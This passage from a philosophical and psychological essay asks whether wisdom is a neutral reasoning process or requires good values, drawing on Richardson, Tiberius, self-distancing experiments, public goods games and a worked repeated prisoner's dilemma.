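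| What being a good parent might mean | What Marta would do about the piano | What else she cares about that stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a child who excels at something | Keep the three hours and hire a better teacher | She wants Ines to trust her with bad news |
| Raising a child who runs her own life | Let Ines decide alone | She thinks twelve-year-olds give up too easily |
| Protecting a child from unhappiness | Stop the lessons | She thinks worthwhile things are often hard |

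All three are ways of being a good parent, so that original end doesn't settle which one Marta should choose. The philosopher Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, addresses the worry that such a choice must be arbitrary. Richardson points out that a person's other ends bear on the choice, including those that conflict. Marta sees that each version clashes with something she values, and tries a fourth, raising a child who sticks with her own choices. This version fits better with the rest of what Marta cares about. It also changes what she wants, because trophies used to matter to her however Ines felt about them, and now they matter only if Ines wants them too.

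Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, distinguishes specifying an end from finding means to it and from applying a rule. He holds that the ends and norms people begin with are not "absolute", meaning that they need not cover every possible act without exception. Marta always believed that parents should support a child's talent, but she never meant this to apply to a child whom practice was making miserable, so she can add that exception without giving up the belief.

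Richardson expects a follower of Hume to call this a purely verbal victory. The critic would say that Marta's other desires changed her ends, and that she used reason only to see where those desires clashed. The critic is right that she needed some desires to start from. But she ended up with a different end, for reasons she can state, rather than a means to an end she already had. She could also have done this badly, by ignoring the crying or choosing whichever version suited her vanity. It is therefore a kind of reasoning about ends, though one that depends heavily on where she began.

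Conflicts between the parts of an end are harder to settle. Wiggins treats the virtues as constituents of happiness. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that the virtues then have no common end by which to settle conflicts between them. If Ines asks whether she is good enough to be a professional, Marta may have to choose between honesty and encouragement, and on Wiggins's view she can rely only on "situational appreciation", the ability to see what a particular case requires. Crifasi prefers a reading of Aristotle that avoids this problem but still gives such judgement a role. Wiggins's position fits what parents experience, but a definition of wisdom that relies on it raises the question of who can tell good appreciation from bad.

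### Ends a person can endorse

Marta could also ask whether she can stand by an end at all, however definite it is. In *The reflective life*, Tiberius (2008) bases an account of wisdom on this kind of question. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she offers a "process" account of the good life rather than a "target" account. She sets out how to choose the goods of life, not which ones to choose. On her view, living well means living a life that can "bear your reflective survey", a phrase she takes from Hume.

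The test is whether a person's values fit together and fit her experience. Marta would first ask whether she finds pursuing the end rewarding, which Tiberius calls life-satisfaction. The competitions have made her tense for a year, which counts against them. She would then ask whether her commitment is stable, and notice that she is keen on prizes after a win and ashamed of herself after a quarrel. She would also ask whether her other values give her reasons to keep it.

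Tiberius describes four virtues that help with this. *Perspective* lets Marta see that a missed prize matters little beside her daughter's distress. *Self-awareness* might show her that she gave up the piano herself and wants Ines to make up for it. *Attentional flexibility* includes knowing when not to reflect, so that she can enjoy dinner with Ines instead of assessing her. The fourth is *optimism*. By the end Marta may have dropped the wish for a prizewinning child, though nobody gave her a list of goods that left it out.

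The reviewer accepts the general strategy but complains that Tiberius never makes clear what life-satisfaction is. Tiberius calls it partly a judgement and partly a feeling, but the questionnaire she relies on measures mostly judgement. The difference could matter to Marta, who might judge that her life as a musician's mother is going well and still dread every Sunday.

Tiberius herself raises the more basic worry that, if the authority of reflection rests on a desire to live a life one can endorse, a person without that desire may have no reason to reflect. She answers that the desire is contingent, since people might have lacked it, but not arbitrary, because it is part of what makes someone a reflective person. The reviewer is inclined to agree, though he finds the argument brief. Her answer should reassure people who already reflect, but it would not require a parent who has never wanted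 to examine her life to start.

### The price of each answer

A definition of wisdom that covers only the choice of means looks neutral because it applies whatever a person's ends are. But it reduces wisdom to cleverness, so a parent who wanted to frighten a child into practising would be fully wise if they found the surest way to do it.

Defining wisdom as skill in choosing means may also limit the advice a wise person can give. Raz reports in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that recent interest in instrumental rationality owes much to arguments that people have reason to take the means to an end only if the end is worth pursuing. Locking the door is a good way to frighten a child, but it seems odd to say that a parent who wants to frighten the child therefore has a reason to lock it. Hume's followers can consistently reply that they claim only that locking it would work. But if wisdom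 is limited to such claims, it gives a wise person no basis for advising people on what they should do.

On the specification and reflective accounts, wisdom judges ends by a procedure, so a theorist doesn't have to choose between a skill at finding means and a fixed list of goods. A devout parent and a secular one could both work carefully through Marta's questions and each have good reasons to change some of what they first wanted. They could still reach different ideas of a good upbringing, and neither would have to adopt the other's values.

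Tiberius's account still contains values, though. She argues that anyone who holds reflective values is already committed to self-direction as well as life-satisfaction. A father who thinks that children and adults alike should follow inherited duties might reflect at length and still deny having this commitment. She argues against him rather than simply excluding him, but he would have to accept a conclusion about what matters in life.

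The procedure can also give grounds for criticizing the developer's adviser, depending on what he wants. If his idea of success includes the respect of decent people, he will see that a closure they would despise would not be a success. If success means only money to him, specifying it in more detail will give him no reason to care about the patients.

### Whether terrible ends could survive reflection

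Suppose a father believes that a good parent teaches his sons to despise and harass neighbours of another faith. In most real cases, he could probably be criticised on all four accounts. He might believe false stories about the neighbours, or care about his sons' safety, which the feud endangers. To test the middle position, suppose instead that his factual beliefs are accurate, that he finds his way of life satisfying and has held to it for thirty years, and that it fits everything else he values.

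Defenders can reply that hardly anyone is like this. Most people care about others to some extent, and reflection can let that concern correct their other aims. Hume offers some support by counting benevolence among the instincts originally implanted in human nature, but he also lists resentment, so reflection could start from a grudge too. Richardson (1994) faces a related difficulty in *Ultimate ends*. The people in his examples of reasoning about ultimate ends start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, and he accepts that he must confront a suspicion of circularity. The father would be a harder test because he starts with neither kind of commitment.

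Another reply is that some preferences are unreasonable however well they fit together. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on AI risk, uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares equally about pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would happily schedule an agonising operation for next Tuesday, though he minds pain as much as anyone when the day comes. Many people think he is making a mistake, even if he has all the facts.

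Sharon Street has defended such a man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog reply to her, repeats her observation that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. Tiberius could then fault him for instability. But if he remained indifferent during the operation, he would have no conflict to discover on reflection. Anyone who still thought him unreasonable would need a standard beyond consistency, such as the principle that the day of the week is no reason to ignore a pain.

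Nearly everyone could accept that standard, and a defender might try to extend it by arguing that ignoring a neighbour's pain because of his faith is no more reasonable than ignoring it because it falls on a Tuesday. The father would answer that faith is the most important difference between people. A critic who rejects his answer may well be right, but she is relying on her own view of what matters, not pointing to a flaw in his reasoning.

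Defenders who don't want to rely on such a view can agree with Whitcomb that an evil person might be wise. Philosophers who find that intolerable can limit which ideas of a good life count. Stichter (2023) does this for practical wisdom, arguing that the ideas people inherit may be mistaken and that virtue needs a "morally appropriate conception of living well". This requirement excludes the father, though he would say Marta's conception is the inappropriate one.

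## How wise reasoning changes with situation and distance from the self

The father who teaches his sons to harass their neighbours is an invented case in which good reflection does not correct a bad aim. Psychologists can test whether reasoning and values change together in ordinary people. If a brief change of viewpoint makes people reason more wisely without changing what they want, process and values are separable in practice. If the improvement depends on people's motives, the two are not completely separable. Most of the relevant experiments use *self-distancing*, which means thinking about one's own problem as an outside observer would.

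### How psychologists score reasoning

Some researchers have people think aloud about a conflict and then score what they say. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, a random sample of adults from Michigan responded to standard stories about conflicts between individuals and between groups. Coders who knew nothing about the speakers' social backgrounds scored the answers for features of wise reasoning. Speakers earn marks for humility only by showing it in their answers. But the conflicts are other people's, and Glück argues that such problems show what people are capable of, which may differ from how they behave during a row with a relative.

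Justin Brienza and colleagues published the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale in 2018. People recall a particular conflict from their own lives, reconstruct its details, and then rate 21 statements about how they reasoned. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from the same people two years apart correlated at .48. The scale therefore measures something lasting, although a person's score can change a good deal. Its correlations with other measures of wisdom were weaker, between .19 and .39.

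Like Ardelt's questionnaire, the scale relies on people's honesty and self-knowledge, and someone who was stubborn throughout an argument may sincerely remember being open-minded. It also doesn't measure whether a strategy suited the occasion, so an employee earns points for seeking a compromise even if her boss is withholding her wages. Some researchers ask people only how useful each strategy would be, but it is easier to agree that one should see a brother-in-law's side than to see it.

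### A friend's trouble and one's own

Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon’s Paradox*, tested whether people reason more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own. They named the effect after the biblical king, who advised others well but managed his own life badly. In their first experiment, about half of 104 students in relationships imagined their own partner confessing to sex with a close friend, and the rest imagined their best friend's partner doing so. The students then rated how much more they would need to know, how important compromise was, and how far they had considered the other people involved. They also listed ways the relationship might develop, which judges counted without knowing which version each student had imagined.

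Students who thought about a friend scored more than one standard deviation higher. Whose problem it was accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores (partial eta squared, ηp² = .25), a large effect for such a small change to the story.

The second experiment tested whether viewpoint explains the difference. All 120 students imagined infidelity by either their own partner or a friend's, but half used "I" and half used a name and "he" or "she". A student called Anna, thinking about her own partner, would ask either "Why am I feeling this way?" or "Why is Anna feeling this way?" Students who used "I" for their own problem scored lowest. Those who used their own names scored higher (ηp² = .06), at roughly the same level as students thinking about a friend. Pronoun choice made no difference for a friend's problem.

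Grossmann and Kross then recruited 469 adults, aged either 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, and used a story about betrayal involving a friend or relative. The gap in wise reasoning between one's own problems and other people's was smaller (.05), and distancing helped less (.015). Older adults were no wiser than younger ones about their own problems. The researchers also dropped a question about people's certainty in their answers, because it was unrelated or even negatively related to the other questions. This is awkward, since recognising the limits of one's knowledge is meant to be one of the main features of wisdom.

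Grossmann and Kross's title says that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap, which is too strong. In their third experiment, the remaining difference fell just short of statistical significance. When they pooled the second and third experiments, the 95 per cent interval for the remaining gap ran from −0.98 to 1.28 standard deviations, which is too wide to rule out a large gap.

### Other experiments with distance

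In *Boosting wisdom* (2011), Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann had already tested distancing on public events that mattered personally to the participants. One experiment concerned the career prospects of unemployed people during a recession, and the other concerned how society would change if the participant's chosen candidate lost the 2008 American presidential election. In both, participants prompted to take a distant view reasoned more wisely. The researchers looked for intellectual humility and *dialecticism*, which the University of Michigan's *Cultivating wisdom* (2011) explains as realising that the world is in flux and the future is likely to change.

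These effects followed a single prompt. In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues tested whether practice would help. They ran a month-long and a week-long experiment with a total of 555 Canadian and American adults. Participants who kept a diary in the third person came to reason significantly more wisely about interpersonal challenges than those in first-person and "no-pronoun" conditions. According to Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, the effects were particularly pronounced for humility and for taking other people's perspectives.

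The researchers registered both experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked. The study is also the best evidence that people can practise the process without being taught values, because the exercise concerned the viewpoint the diarists wrote from, not what they should want.

### Smaller effects in later studies

Later researchers have usually found a gap in the same direction, but much smaller. In *The Wisdom in Virtue*, Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017) asked people about strained relationships in their own lives. Cheng and colleagues adapted this procedure for Chinese and American participants. In both projects, people rated how useful wise strategies would be.

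| Experiment | Participants | Gap between own and others' problems (ηp²) |
|---|---|---|
| Grossmann and Kross, first | 104 students | .25 |
| Grossmann and Kross, second | 120 students | .12 |
| Grossmann and Kross, third | 469 American adults | .05 |
| Huynh and colleagues, first | 267 students | .05 |
| Huynh and colleagues, second | 356 American adults | .01 (not significant) |
| Cheng and colleagues, first | 469 Chinese and American adults | .01 |
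| Cheng and colleagues, second | 378 Chinese and American adults | .01 |
| Cheng and colleagues, third (neutral condition) | 162 Chinese adults | .001 (not significant) |

Xu, Zhang and Wang found an effect of .03 in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox* and suggested that changes in measurement might explain the decline. The gap shrank as researchers moved from four questions to seven and then to about twenty. The early experiments also tested whether people used wise strategies, while the later ones tested whether people approved of them.

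Lin and colleagues combined 20 samples from six studies and estimated the gap at 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 0.42. The gap was 0.61 in studies that included scoring by judges and 0.23 in studies that used the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Lin and colleagues suggest that self-ratings keep people in the first-person view that causes the gap. But four of the five samples in the studies with judges came from Grossmann and Kross, so the measure wasn't the only difference between the two groups of studies.

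The gap between how wisely people reason about their own problems and about other people's was about twice as large in samples of fewer than 100 people as in bigger samples (0.48 against 0.22). This pattern often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Lin and colleagues had too few studies to test for publication bias, so the true gap may be nearer to 0.2. Their analysis covers only this gap and doesn't measure how well distancing exercises work.

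*A Heart and A Mind* found only limited evidence that distance directly improved people's reasoning when they thought about Australian political issues in the third person rather than the first. The paper suggests that distance helps more when a problem concerns someone personally, and that thinking about the future may differ from looking back on a wrong. The second suggestion is less convincing, because the 2008 election experiment also dealt with the political future.

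### Good days and bad days

Wise reasoning also changes when no experimenter intervenes. Progress Focused's *Everyday wisdom is not stable* (2016) describes a diary study by Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen in which 152 people reflected on problems from the previous day. The researchers measured humility, the ability to see the situation from a distance, and consideration of other people's views together with compromise. They found substantial differences between people and from day to day in the same person. A woman might, for example, listen patiently to her son on Monday and refuse to hear her sister out on Tuesday. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, report that wise reasoning varies at least as much within a person across several days as it does between people's averages.

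Part of this variation is probably noise, since a few diary questions can't measure reasoning precisely. But *Wisdom and How to Cultivate It*, a review of experiments and diary studies, concludes that the variation is systematic and that people think more wisely in situations that draw them away from a self-centred view. Grossmann and Brienza accept that people also have lasting tendencies, and regard a trait as the characteristic range of how wisely a person reasons from day to day.

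These findings make it unlikely that wise reasoning simply expresses a person's values, because few people stop caring about fairness from one day to the next. However, motives also fluctuate, so an Aristotelian could say that the woman still valued fairness on Tuesday but wanted more strongly to win. To rule that out, researchers would need to record people's motives as often as their reasoning.

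### Why distance might help

Grossmann and Kross explain the effect by self-focus. Someone absorbed in her own grievance overlooks other people's views, becomes surer of her own, and thinks less about how things will look in a year. Taking an observer's viewpoint weakens that focus, so she can notice what she doesn't know and how other people see the matter. This would explain why, in the second experiment, changing pronouns helped students reason about their own problems but not about a friend's. In the third experiment, though, distance also improved younger adults' reasoning about other people.

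Two later findings are harder to fit with this explanation. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, an experiment on everyday negative events, participants who took a distant view felt more distant (by half a standard deviation) but were no more likely to see the event in a new way. Unexpectedly, they also reported going over what had happened more than immersed participants did.

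Cheng and colleagues had some people recall an awe-inspiring experience, such as an impressive landscape, before considering a conflict. Ratings of wise strategies for a friend's conflict were higher after awe than after a neutral memory (4.16 against 4.02 on a five-point scale), while ratings for people's own conflicts were slightly lower (3.97 against 4.05). Awe therefore produced a gap between ratings for a friend's conflict and for one's own that was absent in the neutral condition. This was unexpected because psychologists think awe makes people feel small and attend less to themselves, which should have helped most with their own conflicts.

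Glück's view that wise behaviour requires people to recognise and regulate their feelings suggests a rival explanation, that distance could work by making painful thoughts bearable. Even an imagined affair makes people feel betrayed, ashamed and angry, and a real one would be worse. Honest reflection can also be painful. Glück writes that to learn from a fight with her teenage daughter, she would have to ask how she contributed to it. That threatens her belief that she is a good mother, so it is easier to blame puberty.

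The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Grossmann and Kross point out that older adults reported less anger in conflicts than younger adults but were no wiser about their own problems, which suggests that coping with emotion and reasoning wisely are separate abilities. But older adults also tend to avoid conflict, and avoiding a feeling isn't the kind of regulation Glück means. In Huynh and colleagues' second study, positive mood predicted how useful people found wise strategies and negative mood didn't, but the study measured general mood rather than anger about the conflict. A better test would calm people without changing their viewpoint, perhaps by letting a week pass.

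Both explanations allow distance to improve a person's reasoning without improving their values. In both, distance removes an obstacle to clear thinking, and selfish people face that obstacle too. A businessman furious with a rival could write about himself in the third person, see the rival's position more clearly, and use what he learned to ruin the rival.

### Whether values stay put

The students in Grossmann and Kross's study spent only a minute thinking with their assigned pronouns. Their lasting values are unlikely to have changed that quickly, which is the simplest argument for separating process from values. But the researchers didn't measure values before and after, and their questions weren't purely about process. One asked whether people should be ready to put the well-being of close others ahead of their personal interests, and agreement raised the wisdom score. Part of the improvement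 in scores could therefore reflect a temporary increase in concern for others.

Experiments with money make it doubtful that distance reliably increases concern for others. *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* combines three studies in which participants decided how much money to keep for themselves. On a ten-dollar scale, those who thought the decision through from a distance kept $7.30 on average, while those who took an immersed view kept $6.78, a small difference (d = 0.20). Distance may have helped people see how to get what they already wanted, which would support the separation of process from values. Or it may have made them care slightly less about the other person, which would mean that viewpoint can affect values, but in the opposite direction from the one Sternberg or Ardelt would want.

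Huynh and colleagues provide the main evidence against completely separating wise reasoning from virtuous motives. They asked people how strongly they wanted to pursue "virtue" and how useful they found wise reasoning strategies. In the first study, students who scored low on the pursuit of virtue rated the strategies as more useful for a friend's conflict than for their own, while students who scored high rated them as about equally useful for both. If virtuous motives remove this difference, a theory of wise reasoning that leaves out motives is incomplete.

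Huynh and colleagues originally reported that their second study confirmed this result, but after they corrected an error in the analysis, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = .067). They also tried to strengthen people's virtuous motives with a values-affirmation exercise, but it had no effect on participants' ratings. They warn readers not to conclude from these correlations that virtue makes people reason more wisely.

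Their measure of virtue is also broad. Only one of its five statements, about contributing to others or the surrounding world, mentions other people. The other four are about pursuing excellence or a personal ideal, doing what one believes in, using the best in oneself, and developing a skill or gaining insight. The developer's adviser in the clinic case could sincerely agree with all four, so those motives can't be what separates him from the residents' adviser.

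In both studies, people who scored higher on virtue did tend to rate wise strategies as more useful, and in the second study this held for friends' conflicts as well as their own. They may be more willing to consider other views, or they may simply give high ratings to anything that sounds admirable. Either way, as with the Berlin correlations, the link does not show that virtue is part of wise reasoning.

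On balance, the data support the view that process and values can be separated, at least in the short term. Researchers have changed how people reason by changing the pronouns they use, while the evidence that virtue alters this effect consists of one significant result and one that narrowly missed significance. The case for separating them would be stronger if the researchers had removed questions about putting others first from the score and tracked people's values over the month of diary writing.

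The separation also fits the clinic case. The adviser may reason more wisely about the closure than the developer, whose money is at stake, because it isn't the adviser's own problem. However, Grossmann and Kross warn that an adviser's interests can also bias his reasoning. If his fee did bias him, writing about himself in the third person might help him see the patients' position more clearly, but these experiments give little reason to expect that he would then want to keep the clinic open.

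## Whether wise reasoning leads to good conduct

Distancing exercises improve people's reasoning, but there is little evidence that they improve people's aims. The longest of these exercises lasted only a month, however, and someone who reasoned wisely for years might still come to treat others well, either because considering their viewpoints makes her care about them or because she notices that treating them well benefits her. If so, a procedural definition of wisdom would not need a moral condition in practice, because few bad people would meet the definition without one.

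### The wise villain

A hypothetical marriage counsellor, Victor, has helped couples in a small town for thirty years. He listens to both sides, admits what he can't tell from an hour's conversation, and usually finds an arrangement both can live with. Then the town drives out his brother, and Victor decides to take revenge. He still sees couples, but now he works out what each couple needs to hear to stay together and tells them something else.

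Dennis Whitcomb's view that a deeply evil person can be wise fits Victor well. Victor can't reliably ruin marriages without knowing what would have saved them, and he knows that as well as he did a year ago, just as a doctor who turns to poisoning still knows medicine. If wisdom consists of understanding life and thinking well about it, Victor is as wise as he was before his change of heart.

Glück's three test questions led her to count moral grounding as a necessary part of wisdom, so she would say that he is no longer wise. She doesn't argue for this view at length, but she suggests looking for characteristics that immediately make a person unwise, whatever their other merits. Malice is an obvious candidate, though Whitcomb's supporters would reject it.

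The two sides can agree on every fact about what Victor knows and will do and still disagree about whether to call him wise, so no experiment will settle their dispute. Researchers can investigate how common people like Victor are, and whether improving someone's reasoning also improves their conduct. The evidence is indirect because, as Glück points out, nobody has put people into real and difficult situations to assess their wisdom, so researchers rely on games, questionnaires and memories.

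### Forty cents and three strangers

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a game with real money. Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017), in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, gave each player 40 cents and told them they were in a group with three anonymous strangers. Players could put any part of the money into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the four.

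If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 80 cents. But a player gets back only half of what she puts in, so she always earns more by giving nothing. If she gives nothing while the other three give everything, she leaves with a dollar and they leave with 60 cents each. The players meet only once, and *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* notes that selfish people then lack their usual reasons to cooperate, such as repeated dealings and reputation. Giving is therefore a real but tiny sacrifice.

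Several earlier experiments found that people give less when they stop to think. Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation Erodes Cooperative Behavior*, report this effect even in how people behave towards competing groups. Grossmann and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on how people think as well as how long.

In their first study, 634 people recruited through an online labour marketplace played the game. Some had to decide within ten seconds, some had to wait at least ten seconds, and the rest had no time limit. Participants also recalled a difficult experience with a friend and rated how they had reasoned about it. Among those who had to wait, people who reported wiser reasoning gave more. In the other two groups, reported wise reasoning had no detectable relationship with giving.

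The results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Waiting seemed to reduce giving among people with low wisdom scores (p = .051) and increase it among people with high scores (p = .177), but neither effect was statistically significant. The effect of waiting depended significantly on wisdom scores when the researchers combined the two groups that hadn't had to wait (p = .019), but narrowly missed significance when they kept all three groups separate (p = .055).

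The researchers also couldn't assign wisdom at random, so some other quality might explain both the wise reasoning and the giving. Trust in other people was one possibility, but the result held when the researchers accounted for it.

In the next two studies, they assigned the viewpoint instead. They told 547 people to think about the game in either the first or the third person. Another 464 saw a banner at the top of each page that read either "here and now" or "bird's-eye view". In both studies, people given the first-person instruction or the "here and now" banner gave less the longer they took to decide, while those given the third-person instruction or the "bird's-eye view" banner gave about as much whether they decided quickly or slowly.

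This is better evidence that viewpoint affects conduct, but the participants chose how long to take, and slow deciders may differ from quick ones in other ways. In the third study, the researchers also told some participants, chosen at random, to wait. The instruction had no significant direct effect on giving under either banner. They found only an indirect effect, in which the instruction led people in the "here and now" group to take longer and, through that, to give less.

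Grossmann and colleagues attribute the results to what people had in mind. When players in the third study listed the main factors in their decision, those who had waited under the "bird's-eye view" banner used more moral language than those who had waited under the other banner. But they made these lists after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. When people in the second study guessed what it was about, those who had thought in the third person more often mentioned generosity or common goals. They may have seen the game that way, or the unusual instruction may have made them suspect a test of generosity.

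In the money experiments from the studies of distanced self-talk, however, people who took a distant view kept slightly more for themselves. Taken together, the experiments don't show that stepping back reliably makes people more generous.

### Compromise inside the score

Another problem is that five of the 22 statements participants rated for the first study's wisdom score concern seeking compromise and resolving the conflict. Someone who likes to compromise will score as wiser and may also give more to a shared pot, and in that case the researchers have partly correlated one kind of cooperation with another.

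Their supplementary results make it possible to check. The table gives the correlations with giving among the people who had to wait.

| Feature of wise reasoning | Statements | Correlation with giving | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for compromise and resolution | 5 | .19 | .007 |
| Taking an outsider's view | 4 | .19 | .010 |
| Recognising change and several possible outcomes | 5 | .18 | .012 |
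| Considering contexts and others' perspectives | 4 | .13 | .077 |
| Intellectual humility | 4 | .10 | .158 |

Compromise correlates most strongly with giving, as a critic would expect. But an outsider's view and the recognition of change correlate almost as strongly, and neither requires concern for other people, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation. Intellectual humility, which the experts surveyed in 2010 ranked first among the characteristics of wisdom, correlates least. With about 200 people, differences this small could easily be due to chance. None of the features accounts for more than about 4 per cent of the variation in giving.

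The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale has the same overlap, since it also gives points for seeking a compromise. *Wisdom, bias, and balance*, a study of 4,463 participants, found that scores appeared independent of people's tendency to deceive themselves or to manage the impression they make. This makes boasting a less likely explanation for high scores, but the overlap remains, since a person can honestly report that she looked for a compromise.

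A researcher could avoid the problem by leaving the compromise statements out of the score before relating it to cooperation. A supporter of the common wisdom model might object that this removes part of wisdom, which is fair if the aim is to measure wisdom as a whole. But testing whether clear thinking produces good conduct requires measuring the two separately.

### Quarrels and rival groups

*Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict* (Ellwood, 2020) describes a study by Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann of wise reasoning in people's own relationships. They asked 243 people about a conflict they expected within two weeks, such as a row with a partner, and measured how wisely they reasoned about it. Two weeks later, 196 reported that the conflict had happened. Those who had reasoned more wisely beforehand felt closer to and more positive about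 the other person, and were more satisfied with how the conflict had unfolded.

Peetz and Grossmann measured reasoning before the outcome, so a good outcome can't have made people remember their earlier thinking as wise. But they didn't assign anyone to reason wisely, so patience might explain both careful thinking before a quarrel and easy forgiveness after it.

Their results also provide little evidence about conduct. In a second study, with 234 participants, wiser reasoners reported more fairness, which the researchers defined as feeling supported, respected and understood. These reports describe how participants perceived the other person's behaviour, not how participants themselves behaved, and nobody asked the other person. Wise reasoning did not directly affect the outcome of the conflict in either study. Peetz and Grossmann conclude that its benefit may lie in how people reflect on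 their experiences, which is valuable but isn't the same as treating others better.

Political and ethnic conflicts are a harder test, because people can be considerate to their families and hostile to outsiders. According to Grossmann and Brienza, research suggests that the benefits of wise reasoning include less polarisation and less hostility between groups. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* (Brienza, Kung and Chao, 2021) examines such benefits in seven studies of people who belonged to a group in a continuing conflict. Five of the studies examined how people's scores on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale related to their attitudes. In the other two, participants did a short online exercise in wise reasoning, and the researchers also measured charitable behaviour towards the other group.

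Only the two experiments can separate cause from correlation, and charitable behaviour is better evidence of conduct than a friendly answer on a questionnaire. But Brienza and colleagues count integrating different interests as part of wise reasoning. An exercise based on their definition could make people kinder by drawing their attention to the other side's interests, so a successful result wouldn't show that humility or attention to context has the same effect.

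Johnson and colleagues write that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and they cite the public goods experiments as evidence. Those experiments support the narrower claim that some people who report wise reasoning give a little more to strangers when they have to stop and think. They don't show that wise reasoners are good people, and because the effect is an average, a minority could still use the same skills to exploit others.

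### When treating others well pays

A selfish person might still behave well if it were in her interest. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it often is, and cite work on repeated games and reputation. The reasoning behind repeated games is easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat.

Suppose the developer from the clinic case regularly hires the same builder. On each project, each can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 3 points (R, the reward). If both cheat, each earns 1 (P, the punishment). If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 (T, the temptation) and the other earns less than 1. On a single project, the developer does better by cheating, whatever the builder does.

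Repetition changes this if the builder is honest until the developer cheats him and then cheats on every later project. The result depends on how much the developer cares about the next project compared with this one. Call that weight δ (delta). It is close to 1 for a patient developer who expects to go on working with the builder, and close to 0 for one who needs money now or is about to leave. If he stays honest, he earns R now, δR from the next project, δ²R from the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If he cheats, he earns T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

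δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Weight on the next project (δ) | Total from staying honest | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

At a weight of 0.9, a developer who cares nothing for the builder will still deal with him honestly. Wise reasoning may make this more likely, since a developer who imagines how the situation could unfold is less likely to overlook the builder's reaction. Grossmann and Brienza give the example of Anne Mulcahy, who took over the troubled Xerox in the early 2000s. She rejected advice to declare bankruptcy, met the people affected and apologised for past mistakes, and later said that doing right by them was also right for the business. The company survived, but one success that researchers picked afterwards can't show how often this approach works.

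Grossmann and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in the public goods game. Someone who takes an observer's view may recognise that she is likely to face a similar dilemma again, and so have more reason to cooperate. This is puzzling as an account of self-interest, because the players were anonymous and met only once, and a purely selfish player who understood that would give nothing. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, explain intuitive giving as a habit from daily life, where cooperation usually succeeds. On their account, deliberation makes people adjust to what serves their interests in the current situation. If they are right, better thinking should make a selfish person cooperate more when it benefits her and less when it doesn't.

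### Where self-interest stops helping

The argument from repetition depends on people meeting often. If a developer gives next year's project a weight of 0.9 and works with the builder every year, honesty is clearly more profitable. If they work together only once every seven years, the weight on their next project falls to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and cheating is slightly more profitable. The developer is equally patient and thoughtful in both cases, but he has less to lose by cheating when the projects are seven years apart.

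For honesty to be more profitable, cheating must also be easy enough to detect. Suppose the builder notices cheating only one time in ten. A developer with a weight of 0.9 who cheats on every project can then expect about 31 points in total, compared with 30 for honesty. Grossmann and Brienza use the diesel fraud at Volkswagen to illustrate foolish leadership, and the fraud ended badly for the company. But frauds that go undetected are missing from such examples, so the known cases may make cheating look less profitable than it is.

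The victims must also be able to retaliate. If the developer still earns 3 points or more after the builder retaliates, the formula requires a weight of at least 1, and no amount of patience is enough to make honesty worthwhile. The clinic's patients are in a weaker position than the builder because they have no contract to cancel and no future project to refuse, so a selfish developer gains nothing by treating them well.

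Reputation can protect people who can't retaliate, because others may refuse to deal with anyone who has mistreated them. But others can judge a person only by what they see. *In short texts, writers who used wise reasoning were judged more favorably* (2020), a conference poster, reports that readers were also more likely to choose such writers as coworkers. That gives people a selfish reason to reason wisely, or at least to write as if they did, but less reason to act well when nobody is looking.

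Even when repetition sustains cooperation, the cooperation may not serve the common good. The developer and a corrupt mayor could deal honestly with each other for decades, because each fears losing the other's help, while harming the residents. Permanent cheating can also be stable. If the developer and the builder both expect to be cheated, neither gains by being honest alone, even if he sees clearly that both would be better off if they trusted each other.

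Self-interest may not reform Victor, even though he lives in a small town, sees the same clients every week and depends entirely on his good name. When a couple separates, they rarely learn that different advice would have kept them together, and some couples separate however good the advice is. His clients see a patient, humble man who listened to both of them, and they may well recommend him to their friends.

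## What debates over state neutrality show about defining wisdom

Victor harms his clients despite his reputation. Anyone who wants to deny that he is wise therefore needs a definition of wisdom with some moral content, and people with other values may complain that this definition favours someone else's values. Political philosophers have long argued over the same complaint about laws. Many liberals hold that the state should be neutral between *conceptions of the good*, or views of what makes a life worth living. Their critics answer that no state can be neutral, or that none should try. The two sides have distinguished several meanings of "neutral", which also apply to definitions of wisdom.

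### Why liberals want a neutral state

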